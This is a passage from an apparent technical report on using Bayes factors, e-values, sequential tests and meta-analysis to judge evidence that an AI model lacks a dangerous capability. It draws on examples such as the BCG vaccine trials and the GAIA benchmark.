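| 0 | A special prior for a background quantity, such as the spread of the measurements | Calibrated at every fixed value of that quantity |
| I | A proper probability distribution that does not depend on the design of the experiment | Calibrated on average, but not at fixed values |
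| II | A proper distribution that depends on the design, such as the sample size | Unclear which prior to use, because the design changes as data arrive |
| III | A prior that changes with the stopping rule, or whose total probability is infinite (unless it is Type 0) | Similar problems to Type II |

The model's success rate is the quantity being tested, so it cannot have a Type 0 prior. An evaluator who chooses the Beta(1, 99) prior before testing has a Type I prior. One who sets b to the planned number of attempts has a Type II prior, and the Bayes factor then depends, oddly, on the plan as well as the results. After 100 failures in a plan of 100 attempts, the factor 1 + n/b is 2. If the evaluator then extends the plan to 200 attempts, b becomes 200 and the same 100 failures give a factor of 1.5.

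A subjective Bayesian, who uses priors only to express personal beliefs, can reply that if the prior really describes what they expect, then averaging over it is right and the stopping rule makes no difference. But they should then also be willing to bet at the odds the prior implies. De Heide and Grünwald offered such a bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use a standard prior that favours success rates near 0 and 100%. The bet paid 11 cents if the true rate was within one percentage point of 0 or 100%, and cost a dollar if it was within one point of 50%. Under that prior it is a good bet, but most of them declined it.

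An evaluator who weights all success rates evenly should also be willing to bet at odds of 99 to 1 that a capable model succeeds on more than 1 in 100 attempts. One who would refuse that bet has no good reason to stop after 19 failures.

Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014), replying to Rouder, agreed that a Bayes factor remains a valid comparison between two hypotheses under any stopping rule, but pointed out that the rule can influence which data researchers collect. The two sides largely address different questions. Rouder asks what to believe, given a prior and some data. A regulator also needs to know how often a testing procedure would clear a dangerous model, and that depends on the model's actual success rate, whatever anyone believed about it beforehand.

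### Ville's inequality

The theory of e-values can answer the regulator's question. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. In that case, no strategy can make the gambler richer on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

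The running Bayes factor for absence can be treated as this fortune, where the gambler bets against presence. Suppose presence means a success rate of exactly 1 in 100, absence means a rate of zero, and the scoring is perfect.

1. The factor starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 1 ÷ 0.99, and a success reduces it to zero.
2. If the capability is present, a failure has probability 0.99 and a success 0.01. The average multiplier is therefore 0.99 × (1 ÷ 0.99) + 0.01 × 0 = 1.
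3. Every further attempt is another fair bet, whatever has happened so far. The average factor therefore stays at 1, and no rule for when to stop can raise it.
4. Let P be the probability that the factor ever reaches 20, and suppose the evaluator stops when it does. Because the factor is never negative, its average is at least 20 × P. That average cannot exceed 1, so P is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

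This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. In general, the probability of ever reaching a factor F is at most 1 ÷ F, even if the evaluator checks after every attempt and sets no limit on the number of attempts.

### Which error does the guarantee limit?

The second step took the average under presence, the hypothesis in the denominator of the Bayes factor for absence. The guarantee always limits the chance of finding strong evidence against the denominator hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. If the evaluator inverts the ratio, absence becomes the denominator hypothesis, and the guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm instead.

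Most existing uses limit false alarms. In meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, the denominator is usually "no effect", because researchers want to avoid reporting an effect that isn't there. Richter and colleagues designed their test to detect whether a language model's behaviour has changed since an earlier check, with "no change" as the denominator. They tried it on models whose safety training they had partly undone. False alarms stayed below 5%, as guaranteed. The test detected the change in almost 80% of the least altered models within 2,000 prompts, but the guarantee doesn't limit how often it misses a change.

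A claim of absence needs the reverse protection, against declaring a capability absent when it is present. The Bayes factor for absence has the right denominator for this, the hypothesis that the capability is present. De Heide and Grünwald note that the guarantee always holds when the denominator is a single exact hypothesis, such as "the rate is 1 in 100". When it covers a range, such as "at least 1 in 100", the guarantee can fail for some of the rates in that range.

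### Setting the presence hypothesis at the threshold rate

The remedy is to calculate the factor as if presence meant a success rate of exactly the threshold. Let t be the threshold rate and p the model's true rate, both as the scorer would record them. With t in place of q1 in the earlier formulas, and q0 below t, one attempt on average multiplies the factor for absence by

(1 − p) × (1 − q0) ÷ (1 − t) + p × q0 ÷ t.

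This average is exactly 1 when p equals t, and lower when p is higher, because successes are more common. It is therefore at most 1 for every true rate at or above the threshold, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching a factor of 20 is at most 5% for any of these rates.

The next table compares this choice with two that spread the weight over a range. It assumes that absence means a rate of zero and that the scoring is perfect, so a single success ends the run.

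| Presence hypothesis | Failures to reach 20 | Chance if true rate is 1 in 10 | Chance if 1 in 100 | Chance if 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weight, 0 to 100% | 19 | 14% | 83% | 98% |
| Even weight, 1% to 100% | 17 | 17% | 84% | 98% |
| Exactly 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost 0 | 5% | 74% |
| Exactly 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5% |

The second row is the most troubling, because a test of "at least 1 in 100" would clear a model whose rate is exactly 1 in 100 in 84% of evaluations. The 74% in the third row does not violate the guarantee, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 is below that row's threshold. But the threshold therefore has to be no higher than the lowest dangerous rate.

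Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a harmful model getting a clean record, and calculates how often this would happen with existing sets of test prompts. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, 59% of the time. It would pass the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time.

If absence means exactly zero, checking after every attempt makes little difference, because the Bayes factor can only rise steadily or drop to zero. The guarantee is more useful when absence allows a few successes. Suppose absence means a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the threshold is 1 in 100. The factor reaches 20 after 332 attempts with no successes, 587 with one or 842 with two. The evaluator can keep going after a success, and the overall chance of clearing a model whose rate is at the threshold stays at or below 5%.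 This takes more attempts than the three significance tests described earlier, which needed 299, 473 and 628 but together had a 9% chance of the same error.

This guarantee requires a capable model to have at least the threshold chance of success on each attempt, whatever the earlier results were. The attempts don't have to be independent, but a fault that makes every attempt fail would violate this condition. The factor must also include every attempt, because an evaluator who discards a run after a success and starts again has another 5% chance of error each time.

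Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) control the same kind of error in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method keeps an upper limit on the probability that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, and testing stops when it falls below a chosen level. The method also works by betting. Each session without a new kind of failure adds evidence that the probability is low, and each new kind of failure reduces that evidence.

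On records of real coding sessions, this method gave tighter limits than a standard method that is valid only when the sample size is fixed in advance. However, its basic form assumes that test sessions are a random sample of the tasks the system will be given after release. That assumption suits accidental failures, such as deleting a database, better than capabilities that only a skilled attacker would bring out.

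### How high should the factor be?

A factor of 20 is only a convention. The stopping level can instead come from Kaur's cost-based standard, mentioned earlier. Releasing the model is the better choice when the probability of presence times the cost of a missed danger is no greater than the probability of absence times the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging this gives

required Bayes factor for absence = prior odds of presence × (cost of a missed danger ÷ cost of a needless delay).

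Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has the capability, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a delay, the Bayes factor in favor of absence must reach about 11. With a threshold success rate of 1 in 100, that takes 240 failures in a row. If a missed danger is 10,000 times as bad, the factor must reach about 1,111, which takes 698 failures in a row.

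By Ville's inequality, requiring a factor of 1,111 limits the chance of clearing a model at the threshold to 0.09%, whereas requiring a factor of 11 limits it only to 9%. An optimistic prior can therefore justify a procedure that would clear a worrying share of dangerous models. A regulator who doesn't fully trust the prior could also set a maximum error rate and require whichever factor is higher.

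Kaur's rule uses the evidence so far to compare releasing the model with holding it back. It leaves out the value of further tests, which may be worth running even after the Bayes factor reaches the required level if they need few resources and a missed danger would be very harmful.

Software that ends evaluations early can be especially risky for rare capabilities, because it may stop before the first success. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a package that tries to prevent this. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the package by default multiplies the uncertainty by five before deciding whether to stop. Erring toward more testing is sensible, but evaluators who want to limit the chance of missing a capability would still need to calculate what that setting achieves at their threshold rate.

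### Sequential tests and the trials they save

A complete stopping rule also needs a point at which evaluators give up on showing absence. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, includes one. Testing stops when the likelihood ratio between two exact hypotheses crosses an upper or lower boundary. If the hypotheses are a threshold success rate for presence and a lower one for absence, this ratio is the Bayes factor for absence. An evaluator might declare absence when it reaches 20 and presence when it falls to 1/20.

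Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to dangerous capabilities. They report that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed-length test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Whether an evaluator saves that many trials depends on how the absence hypothesis is defined.

If absence means a success rate of zero, Wald's test takes as many attempts as a fixed-length test, which is 299 at a threshold of 1 in 100. Wald's test saves attempts when absence allows occasional successes, because a fixed-length test must then be long enough to tolerate them. Suppose absence means a rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is still 1 in 100, and the evaluator wants no more than a 5% chance of each kind of error. The fixed-length test takes 628 attempts and allows two successes. If the model's true rate is 1 in 1,000, Wald's test takes about 420 attempts on average, a third fewer.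 Most of the saving comes from the 72% of runs that have no success in the first 332 attempts and stop there.

Some runs are much longer than average. Two successes can extend the test to 842 attempts, and in principle it has no maximum length. If the true success rate is about 1 in 255, which lies between the two hypotheses, the logarithm of the Bayes factor has no tendency to rise or fall, so a run can continue for a long time before it reaches either boundary. These calculations also assume independent trials with a constant success rate, so an evaluator whose prompts include groups of near-copies may not save as many attempts.

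Evaluators often review results in batches, for example at the end of each week. Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, show how to plan such reviews. Given the boundaries and review dates, their method calculates how often a study will end with correct or misleading evidence for each hypothesis, and how large the study is likely to be. Researchers usually estimate these figures by simulating thousands of studies, but Pawel and Held calculate them directly by translating the boundaries into limits on a standard test statistic.

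One of their simulated runs shows why the boundary for absence matters. The effect was real, but the Bayes factor for "no effect" rose above 3 after about 20 observations. After about 50, it fell quickly, passing 1/3 and then 1/10. A researcher who checked the data while the Bayes factor was above 3 and stopped there would have wrongly concluded that there was no effect. This is unsurprising, because with a boundary of 3, Ville's inequality limits the probability of this error only to one in three, even against a single exact alternative. Checking less often can only reduce the chance of crossing the boundary by mistake.

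Pawel and Held's quick calculation relies on estimates that follow a bell curve. Results with no successes, or only one, in several hundred attempts are too lopsided for that. Evaluators of rare capabilities can use the same planning questions, but should calculate the answers from the exact probability of each possible number of successes.

### Choosing the next task in light of earlier results

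Evaluators may also want to use the results so far to choose what to test next. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) do this to estimate a new model's average score on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. Their method uses the records of earlier models to predict which questions the new model will answer correctly, then favours the questions that should be most informative. It places a separate bet against every possible score, and removes a score from the range of plausible scores when the bet against it has grown enough.

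Poor predictions make the range shrink more slowly, but it remains valid because the method accounts for each question's chance of being picked. In experiments on artificial data, no rule for choosing questions was best everywhere, and choosing uniformly at random was often competitive. In one comparison, the rule designed to gather evidence fastest did much worse than random choice, because it was very unlikely to pick some questions and the method then had to bet cautiously. Progress was also slower when the new model differed a lot from earlier ones, which is likely when evaluators are looking for a capability that no earlier model had.

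Evaluators have less freedom in choosing tasks when they want to claim absence. The 5% guarantee holds only if a capable model would have at least the threshold chance of success on each new attempt. Evaluators can therefore follow up on the tasks where a model came closest to succeeding, since this should raise its chances. If they switch to tasks that even a capable model would rarely complete, each failure is weaker evidence of absence but still raises the calculated factor by the same amount.

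## How do Bayes factors combine studies in a cumulative meta-analysis?

Evidence about a question usually comes from several teams, each with its own methods and sample size. Medical researchers pool such results in a meta-analysis. In a cumulative meta-analysis, they repeat the calculation whenever a new study appears. In these analyses, the absence hypothesis is usually the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect.

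### Why repeated significance tests cause trouble

A meta-analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after every new study has the same problem as an evaluator who keeps extending a test. Suppose a treatment does nothing and studies of equal size appear one after another. If the analyst tests the pooled results at the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19% after ten studies and about 25% after 20. The team running a single trial can correct for this by fixing the number of analyses and the maximum sample size in advance. A meta-analyst usually can't, because nobody knows how many teams will study the question.

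Ter Schure and Grünwald (2022), in *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, describe the permitted false-positive rate as something that a test uses up. One of their examples is CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine trial, which recorded 83 infections in the vaccine group and 145 in the placebo group. They calculate that the vaccine prevented about 43% of infections. The US regulator wanted evidence that a vaccine prevented more than 30%, but the trial's confidence interval ran from 25.3% to 57.1%. This final analysis used up the rest of the permitted false-positive rate, so any further test, including a later meta-analysis with new trials, would push the chance of a false positive above the planned level.

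The same trial still gives a usable likelihood ratio. The observed infections were 1.84 times as probable if the vaccine prevented 50% of cases as if it prevented 30%. That is weak evidence, but the next trial's results can raise or lower this ratio.

### The updating rule

The rule for adding a study is:

The Bayes factor for absence of the capability after k studies is the Bayes factor after the first k − 1 studies multiplied by the Bayes factor from study k, which is calculated given the earlier results.

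"Given the earlier results" means that the analyst must judge the new study using beliefs already updated on the earlier studies, not the original prior. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the same task, and each records 19 failures in 19 attempts. Under the presence hypothesis, all success rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely before either test.

1. The first laboratory's failures give a factor of 20.
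2. They also make high success rates implausible. If the capability is present, the expected success rate falls from 50% to about 5%.
3. With beliefs updated in this way, 19 further failures have a probability of about 51% under presence. The second laboratory's factor is therefore 1 ÷ 0.51, or 1.95.
4. The combined factor is 20 × 1.95 = 39, which is exactly what a single laboratory would get from 38 failures.

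Whichever laboratory reports first contributes the 20, but the final figure is the same in either order.

Datta and colleagues give the general rule for studies that share one effect, which is to multiply the likelihoods of all the studies first and then average once over the prior. Calculating a factor of 20 for each laboratory and multiplying them to get 400 would be a mistake, because the second 20 assumes that the success rate could still be anything, as if the first laboratory had never tested the model. *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials* (2024) instead averages within each study and then multiplies the results, a method it calls "exceptionally simple", but its formula gives every study its own true effect, so one study's evidence about the size of its effect has no bearing on the next.

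Multiplying separate factors is correct when both hypotheses specify exact success rates. If presence means a success rate of exactly 1 in 100, earlier failures cannot change what that hypothesis predicts for later trials. If two laboratories each observe 299 failures, each has a factor of about 20, and the combined factor is about 400. Setting the presence hypothesis at the threshold rate therefore makes results easier to combine. It also limits the chance of clearing a dangerous model.

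### Five models and the null each one tests

The true effect of a treatment may vary between studies because patients, doses and procedures differ. Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. Five models for Bayesian meta-analysis handle it in different ways, and they do not all test the same null hypothesis.

| Model | Assumption about the true effects | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | Every study has the same effect | The shared effect is zero |
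| Random effects | Effects vary around an average, following a bell curve | The average effect is zero |
| Fixed effects | Each study has its own effect, with no assumed link to the others | Every study's effect is zero |
| Marginalised random effects (hybrid) | As for random effects, but studies may also agree more closely than chance would predict | The average effect is zero |
| Model-averaged (hybrid) | Either common effect or random effects, weighted by plausibility | The shared or average effect is zero |

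An analyst who assumes a common effect when the effects differ between studies will be overconfident in the result, and one who uses a random-effects model when they don't differ will understate the evidence. The usual test for heterogeneity is a poor guide to which model to use, because it often misses heterogeneity when there are only a few studies.

The two hybrids avoid an all-or-nothing choice. The first lets the estimated variance between studies fall below zero. A true variance can't be negative, but a negative estimate is a useful warning that the studies agree suspiciously well, perhaps because they share a bias or someone fabricated data. The second, described in *Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis in Medicine* (2021), uses four hypotheses: no effect or some effect, each with and without heterogeneity. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the two "no effect" hypotheses, does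 the same for the two "some effect" hypotheses, and measures how far the data have shifted the odds between the two totals.

The fixed-effects null is much stricter than the others because it requires the true effect to be zero in every study. Each new study therefore adds another condition. A real effect in any study makes the null false, even if the effects average out to zero.

The models can give very different answers, as a simulation of ten studies shows. The true effects averaged zero, and their standard deviation ranged from 0 to 1. At a standard deviation of about 0.75, the fixed-effects model typically gave very strong evidence against its null, while the other four models gave mild evidence for theirs. These results are compatible because the fixed-effects null, that every effect is zero, was false, while the random-effects null, that the effects average zero, was true.

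With little or no heterogeneity, the random-effects model gave the weakest support for a zero average, because it allowed for differences between studies that weren't there. The marginalised model gave the strongest support, excluding the fixed-effects model, which has a different null. When heterogeneity was large, the random-effects model and both hybrids gave almost identical results.

For a dangerous capability, the demanding null, which requires the capability to be absent on every task, may be the right one. A drug can help in one study and harm in another, so its effects can average to zero. A success rate cannot be negative, so an average of exactly zero means a rate of zero on every task. The two nulls differ if absence means a success rate "below 1 in 100", because the average could be below that level even if the model succeeds far more often on one task.

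### What goes wrong when separate Bayes factors are multiplied

The best-known dispute over multiplying Bayes factors began with the psychologist Daryl Bem, who claimed in 2011 that people can sense future events. Wagenmakers and three colleagues responded with Bayes factors for Bem's experiments. Rouder and Morey, in *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of Bem's ESP claim*, objected that this approach could not measure the total evidence across experiments, and calculated combined factors instead. These favoured Bem's claim only slightly for neutral images, by a factor of 3.23, and for erotic images, by 1.57. For emotional images that were not erotic, the factor was about 40, or 0.025 as a factor for the absence of an effect. Rouder and Morey still thought this was far too little to overcome reasonable scepticism about extrasensory perception.

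They object that several small studies can each weakly favour the null while the pooled data favour an effect. For example, suppose each study compares two groups and finds a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.3. Each result on its own is compatible with no effect. Under the presence hypothesis, the prior for the effect is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a common default. The next table compares the correct Bayes factor for absence, assuming all the studies share the same true effect, with the product of their separate Bayes factors.

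| Number of studies | Correct factor for absence | Product of separate factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.075 | About 2,650 |

After ten studies, the correct factor favours an effect by about 13 to 1, while the product favours no effect by about 2,650 to 1. In a single study, a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance, and the prior gives substantial weight to larger effects, so the result leans towards the null. Ten studies that all find 0.3 are very hard to explain by chance. The product does not reflect this agreement because multiplying the factors assumes that each study measures a new, unrelated effect.

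Some researchers deliberately multiply Bayes factors to test a theory across studies that measure different things. If one study counts infections and another measures antibody levels, averaging their effects would make little sense, but both may be evidence about whether a vaccine works. The researchers are then testing whether the theory's prediction holds in every study, which is close to the fixed-effects question.

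The product still needs careful interpretation. Heck and Groot point out in *Specifying meaningful joint hypotheses across studies* that multiplying the factors also creates a joint alternative, which is that the alternative hypothesis holds in every study. Researchers rarely choose this joint alternative on purpose, and it may not correspond to any theory.

In capability testing, multiplying Bayes factors across tasks can greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a model fails tests on ten different tasks, and each set of failures gives a factor of 20 in favor of the model being unable to do that task. The product is about 10 trillion, but it compares the hypothesis that the model can do none of the tasks with the hypothesis that it can do all ten. If the concern is that the model can do exactly one, and each task is equally likely to be that one, the combined factor is only 20, because the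 failures on the other nine tasks are equally probable under both hypotheses and cancel.

### Two real meta-analyses

The choice of model affects conclusions. In the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, of five studies on exercise and seroma after breast-cancer surgery, an ordinary test finds a significant effect under the common-effect model (p = 0.024) but not under the random-effects model (p = 0.194). The standard test for heterogeneity was not significant (p = 0.101), but with five studies it had little chance of detecting heterogeneity.

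The probability of real differences between the studies was 92% under the marginalised model and 65% under the model-averaged approach. The common-effect result assumes there are no such differences, which is probably false. Under the other four models, the Bayes factors only mildly favour no effect. More studies are needed, and an analyst using Bayes factors can add them without first calculating how much of a permitted error rate is left.

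The evidence was much clearer in a meta-analysis of ten studies that compared how well people with and without a language impairment learn patterns from sequences, such as the structure of overheard speech. Support for a difference between the groups was very strong or extreme under all five models. Under the fixed-effects model, though, the cumulative evidence for a difference fell for a while because the sixth, seventh and eighth studies favoured no difference.

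Ville's inequality limits how often a running Bayes factor reaches a misleadingly high value, but whether this limit holds also depends on the model. The limit on false findings of an effect always holds under the common-effect and fixed-effects models, because "no effect" is an exact hypothesis in both. Under the random-effects model, the hypothesis that the average effect is zero doesn't specify the amount of heterogeneity, and the limit can fail for some amounts. In numerical checks, the worst violations occurred with a prior that gave most weight to small heterogeneity.

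### Accumulation bias

The number of studies in a meta-analysis often depends on what the early ones found, because an exciting first result attracts replications and a disappointing one may end the research. As a result, the series as a whole is not a fair sample, even though each study in it is. Ter Schure, Grünwald and colleagues (2019), in *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis*, call this distortion accumulation bias. It would exist even if researchers published everything, because it comes from studies that nobody carried out.

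Their "Gold Rush" example shows the size of the effect. A treatment does nothing, and researchers decide whether to run a second study based on the result of the first. They always run one after a significant positive result, never after a significant negative result, and 10% of the time after a non-significant result.

- By chance, 2.5% of first studies are significantly positive, and all of these get a successor.
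- About 95% are non-significant, and a tenth of these, or 9.5% of the total, get a successor.
- False positives are therefore 2.5 out of every 12 first studies that get a successor, or about 21%, compared with 2.5% of all first studies.

The average first result in a continuing series is then about half a standard error above zero, although there is no true effect. An ordinary p-value does not account for this. Correcting the p-value would require knowing fully how researchers decided which studies to run and when to combine them, which ter Schure and colleagues argue is impossible.

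Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because the chance that someone runs another study cancels out of the ratio, which is also why they remain valid under optional stopping. The same applies when the decision to continue favors ending on a reassuring result, which matters for claims that a capability is absent. If a regulator orders more tests after every alarming result and stops after a reassuring one, the series will tend to end on good news, but the likelihood ratio remains correct as long as it includes every result.

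A Bayesian conclusion still depends on the prior odds. In the doctoral thesis *ALL-IN meta-analysis*, Ter Schure (2022) simulated an extreme gold rush, in which only significant positive results led to another study. There were ten ineffective treatments for every effective one, and the analyst accepted an effect when the posterior odds reached 16 to 1. Among the three-study series that met this threshold, real effects outnumbered false ones by about 30 to 1. The ratio was about 32 to 1 without the gold rush, so the biased selection did little harm.

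But the analyst in this simulation knew the true prior odds. An analyst who assumed even odds would have overstated the posterior odds tenfold. Ter Schure adds that prior odds are hard to set in retrospect, because an analyst who already knows the results may let them influence the prior and so count them twice.

### ALL-IN meta-analysis and the BCG vaccine trials

Ter Schure and Grünwald's ALL-IN meta-analysis ("Anytime Live and Leading INterim") puts these ideas into practice. For each trial, researchers keep a running likelihood ratio between an exact null and an exact minimum effect that would matter. They multiply the ratios from all the trials, including unfinished ones, and can use the result to decide whether to start, extend or stop a trial. If they want a ratio of 400 in favour of an effect and the first trial reaches 8, the ratios from later trials need to multiply to 50.

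Ter Schure, Ly and colleagues (2022) used the method in *Bacillus Calmette-Guérin vaccine to reduce COVID-19 infections and hospitalisations in healthcare workers* to combine six trials of the BCG vaccine against COVID-19, with 4,433 participants. Doctors normally use BCG against tuberculosis, but earlier research suggested that it might protect against other infections too, and once the pandemic began, more than 20 trials were soon testing it against COVID-19. Before seeing any results, a steering committee decided that the smallest worthwhile benefit was a hazard ratio of 0.8, meaning that people given BCG caught COVID-19 at 80% of the rate of those not given it.

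The published e-values compare this benefit with no effect, so their reciprocals are Bayes factors for absence:

| Trial | Infections with BCG | Infections without BCG | Factor for absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 96 | 110 | 0.53 |
| South Africa | 90 | 82 | 10.3 |
| United States | 18 | 13 | 2.1 |
| Denmark | 36 | 27 | 3.6 |
| Hungary | 2 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Brazil | 9 | 11 | 0.95 |
| All six | 251 | 244 | 42 |

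We can multiply the six factors because every trial compared the same two exact hypotheses. The product favours no effect over a 20% reduction by about 42 to 1. The Dutch trial alone slightly favoured the reduction, and the Hungarian trial could still add a little evidence even though it recruited only ten people. By Ville's inequality, if BCG had cut infections by 20% or more in every trial, the product would have had at most a 1 in 42 chance of ever getting this high.

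The estimated hazard ratio was 1.02, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.35. The interval narrowly includes the 20% reduction that the Bayes factor counts so strongly against. The factor is more decisive because it compares 0.8 only with a ratio of exactly 1, which is very close to the estimate. It also provides little evidence about smaller benefits. By ter Schure and Grünwald's approximation, the same infections favour no effect over a 10% reduction by only about 2.7 to 1.

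The trials also counted hospital admissions, with 13 in the BCG group and 7 in the other. These counts favour no effect over a hazard ratio of 0.7 by about 4 to 1, but they also favour harm over no effect by about 2.2 to 1. The factor of 4 is therefore modest evidence against a benefit rather than evidence that BCG makes no difference. Ter Schure and colleagues sensibly drew no conclusion about admissions.

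A secondary analysis added a seventh trial, from Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, which had detected most infections through antibody tests. That trial favoured a benefit by about 2 to 1, so the combined Bayes factor for no benefit fell from 42 to about 21. One modest study can halve the combined factor, which is a reason to report each study's contribution as well as the total.

The method did not influence the trials as its designers had hoped. Legal and funding restrictions delayed the data, and no one used the interim results to stop or change a trial. The committee had also set a threshold for declaring a benefit but none for declaring no worthwhile benefit. Looking back, ter Schure and Grünwald calculate that the evidence could have ruled out a 30% reduction by around the start of 2021, early enough to advise against starting new trials or extending recruitment.

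The joint null hypothesis was that BCG had no effect in any trial, so a strong result in one trial could have been enough to reject it. The researchers accepted this because they included only trials in which they expected any effect to be in the same direction. They put trials in elderly people into a separate meta-analysis because a vaccine that helped younger immune systems might have harmed older ones.

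## Are the tests in an evaluation suite alike enough to be combined?

The researchers who combined the BCG trials expected any effect of the vaccine to be in the same direction in every trial. An evaluation suite, a set of tests whose results developers cite together to support one claim about a model, is usually more mixed and may include quiz questions, programming tasks and red-team campaigns. An evaluator who adds up the model's failures as if all the tests were alike can greatly overstate the evidence that the capability is absent.

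### What pooling assumes

Suppose you test a box of 20 batteries one at a time. You have no reason to expect the third battery to differ from the tenth, so any sequence of good and dead batteries is as probable as the same results in a different order. Statisticians call such results exchangeable. If you learn that the last five batteries came from an old box, the results are no longer exchangeable, because you expect those five to do worse.

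Exchangeable results need not be independent. If the first three batteries are dead, you will suspect a bad batch and expect the fourth to be dead too. In the 1930s, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely behaves as if every trial had the same unknown success rate and the results were independent given that rate. The earlier formulas for a run of failures rely on this. They use the number of failures and ignore which tasks the model failed, which is reasonable only if the evaluator has no prior reason to treat some tasks differently.

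### How evaluation suites differ from a box of batteries

Evaluators usually know that some tasks are harder than others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents at three levels of difficulty, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten. After one failure at such a task, nine more are almost certain, so they add little evidence.

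Tests may also measure different things. The eight suites that Kaur reviewed include XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz. Developers cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about releasing a model. But a perfect score on XSTest would show only that the model answers harmless questions, which is no evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability.

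Even within one test, the unit of counting can be unclear. In its report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. As Kaur points out, users receive responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were affected, so the responses to a single prompt were clearly related.

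The mismatch is greater between a quiz and a human-uplift trial. The quiz estimates the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the trial estimates the difference in performance on a task between people who have the model's help and people who don't. An average of those two numbers has no useful meaning. Both results can still be evidence about whether the model is dangerous, provided the evaluator states how probable each would be if the model were dangerous and if it weren't.

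For example, suppose a dangerous model would fail the quiz 5% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time. A failed quiz then gives a Bayes factor of 10 for absence. Suppose also that the trial finds no uplift 20% of the time if the model is dangerous and 95% of the time if it is harmless, which gives a factor of 4.75. The combined factor is the product, 47.5, only if the quiz result doesn't help predict the trial result once we know whether the model is dangerous. But a dangerous model that fails the quiz may have gaps in its knowledge that also make it less helpful to people. If the trial finds no uplift for 60% of such models, its factor is only about 1.6, and the combined factor is about 16.

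### Three claims that a suite could support

Three of the five models for meta-analysis correspond to claims that a developer might make about a suite.

| Claim | Meta-analytic model | Assumption about the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability is low | Common effect | Every task measures the same ability, with the same success rate |
| Average success is low | Random effects | Success rates vary, and the tasks are a sample from a larger pool |
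| No task here can be solved | Fixed effects | Each task has its own success rate, with no assumed link to the others |

Evidence that the capability is absent accumulates fastest under the common-effect model, because a failure at any task counts fully against success at all the others. This model is also the least plausible, given how much the results on GAIA varied from task to task. The random-effects model allows success rates to vary between tasks and supports a claim about similar tasks outside the suite. The fixed-effects model requires the fewest assumptions, but its conclusion covers only the tasks the evaluators tested.

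The claim a developer needs to support depends on how the tasks could lead to harm. A model that always completes one of 100 tasks and never completes the others has an average success rate of 1%. If each task is a separate route to the same harm, a low average is poor reassurance. The developer needs to show that the model can't follow any route, including those the evaluators didn't list.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, follow this reasoning in a mathematical model of testing. They rank tests by the severity of the danger that each can detect, and estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test finds. Failures at other tests don't lower this estimate, though they would lower an average. The estimate is only a lower bound, however, because the system may have a more serious capability that the tests missed.

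When there are many possible routes to a capability, the evaluator needs stronger evidence that each one is closed. Suppose there are ten unrelated routes, the evaluator starts with even odds on each, and the tests give a Bayes factor of 20 in favor of each being closed. Each route is then about 95% likely to be closed, but the chance that all ten are closed is only 61%. To be 95% sure that all ten are closed, the evaluator would need a factor of about 195 for each.

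The problem is easier if harm requires every step of a chain. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on each of three steps and never on the fourth has an average success rate of 67.5%, but it can never complete the chain. Evaluators therefore need strong evidence that the model can't do only one of the steps, and they can concentrate their attempts on the one that looks hardest. They must also show that an attacker could not get past that step another way, such as by doing it without the model. If several chains lead to the same harm, each needs at least one step that the attacker cannot complete or avoid.

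### Why 300 failures may count for very little

Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts. If having the capability means an average success rate of 1 in 100 and lacking it means a rate of zero, the Bayes factor for absence is about 20, provided the attempts are independent.

Now suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten at each of 30 tasks, and success rates vary across tasks as the GAIA results suggest. If the capability is present, the system succeeds half the time on 2% of the tasks in the wider pool and never on the rest, so its average success rate is still 1 in 100.

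1. For a capable model, a given task has a 98% chance of being impossible, in which case all ten attempts fail.
2. It has a 2% chance of being solvable half the time, in which case all ten attempts fail with probability 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000.
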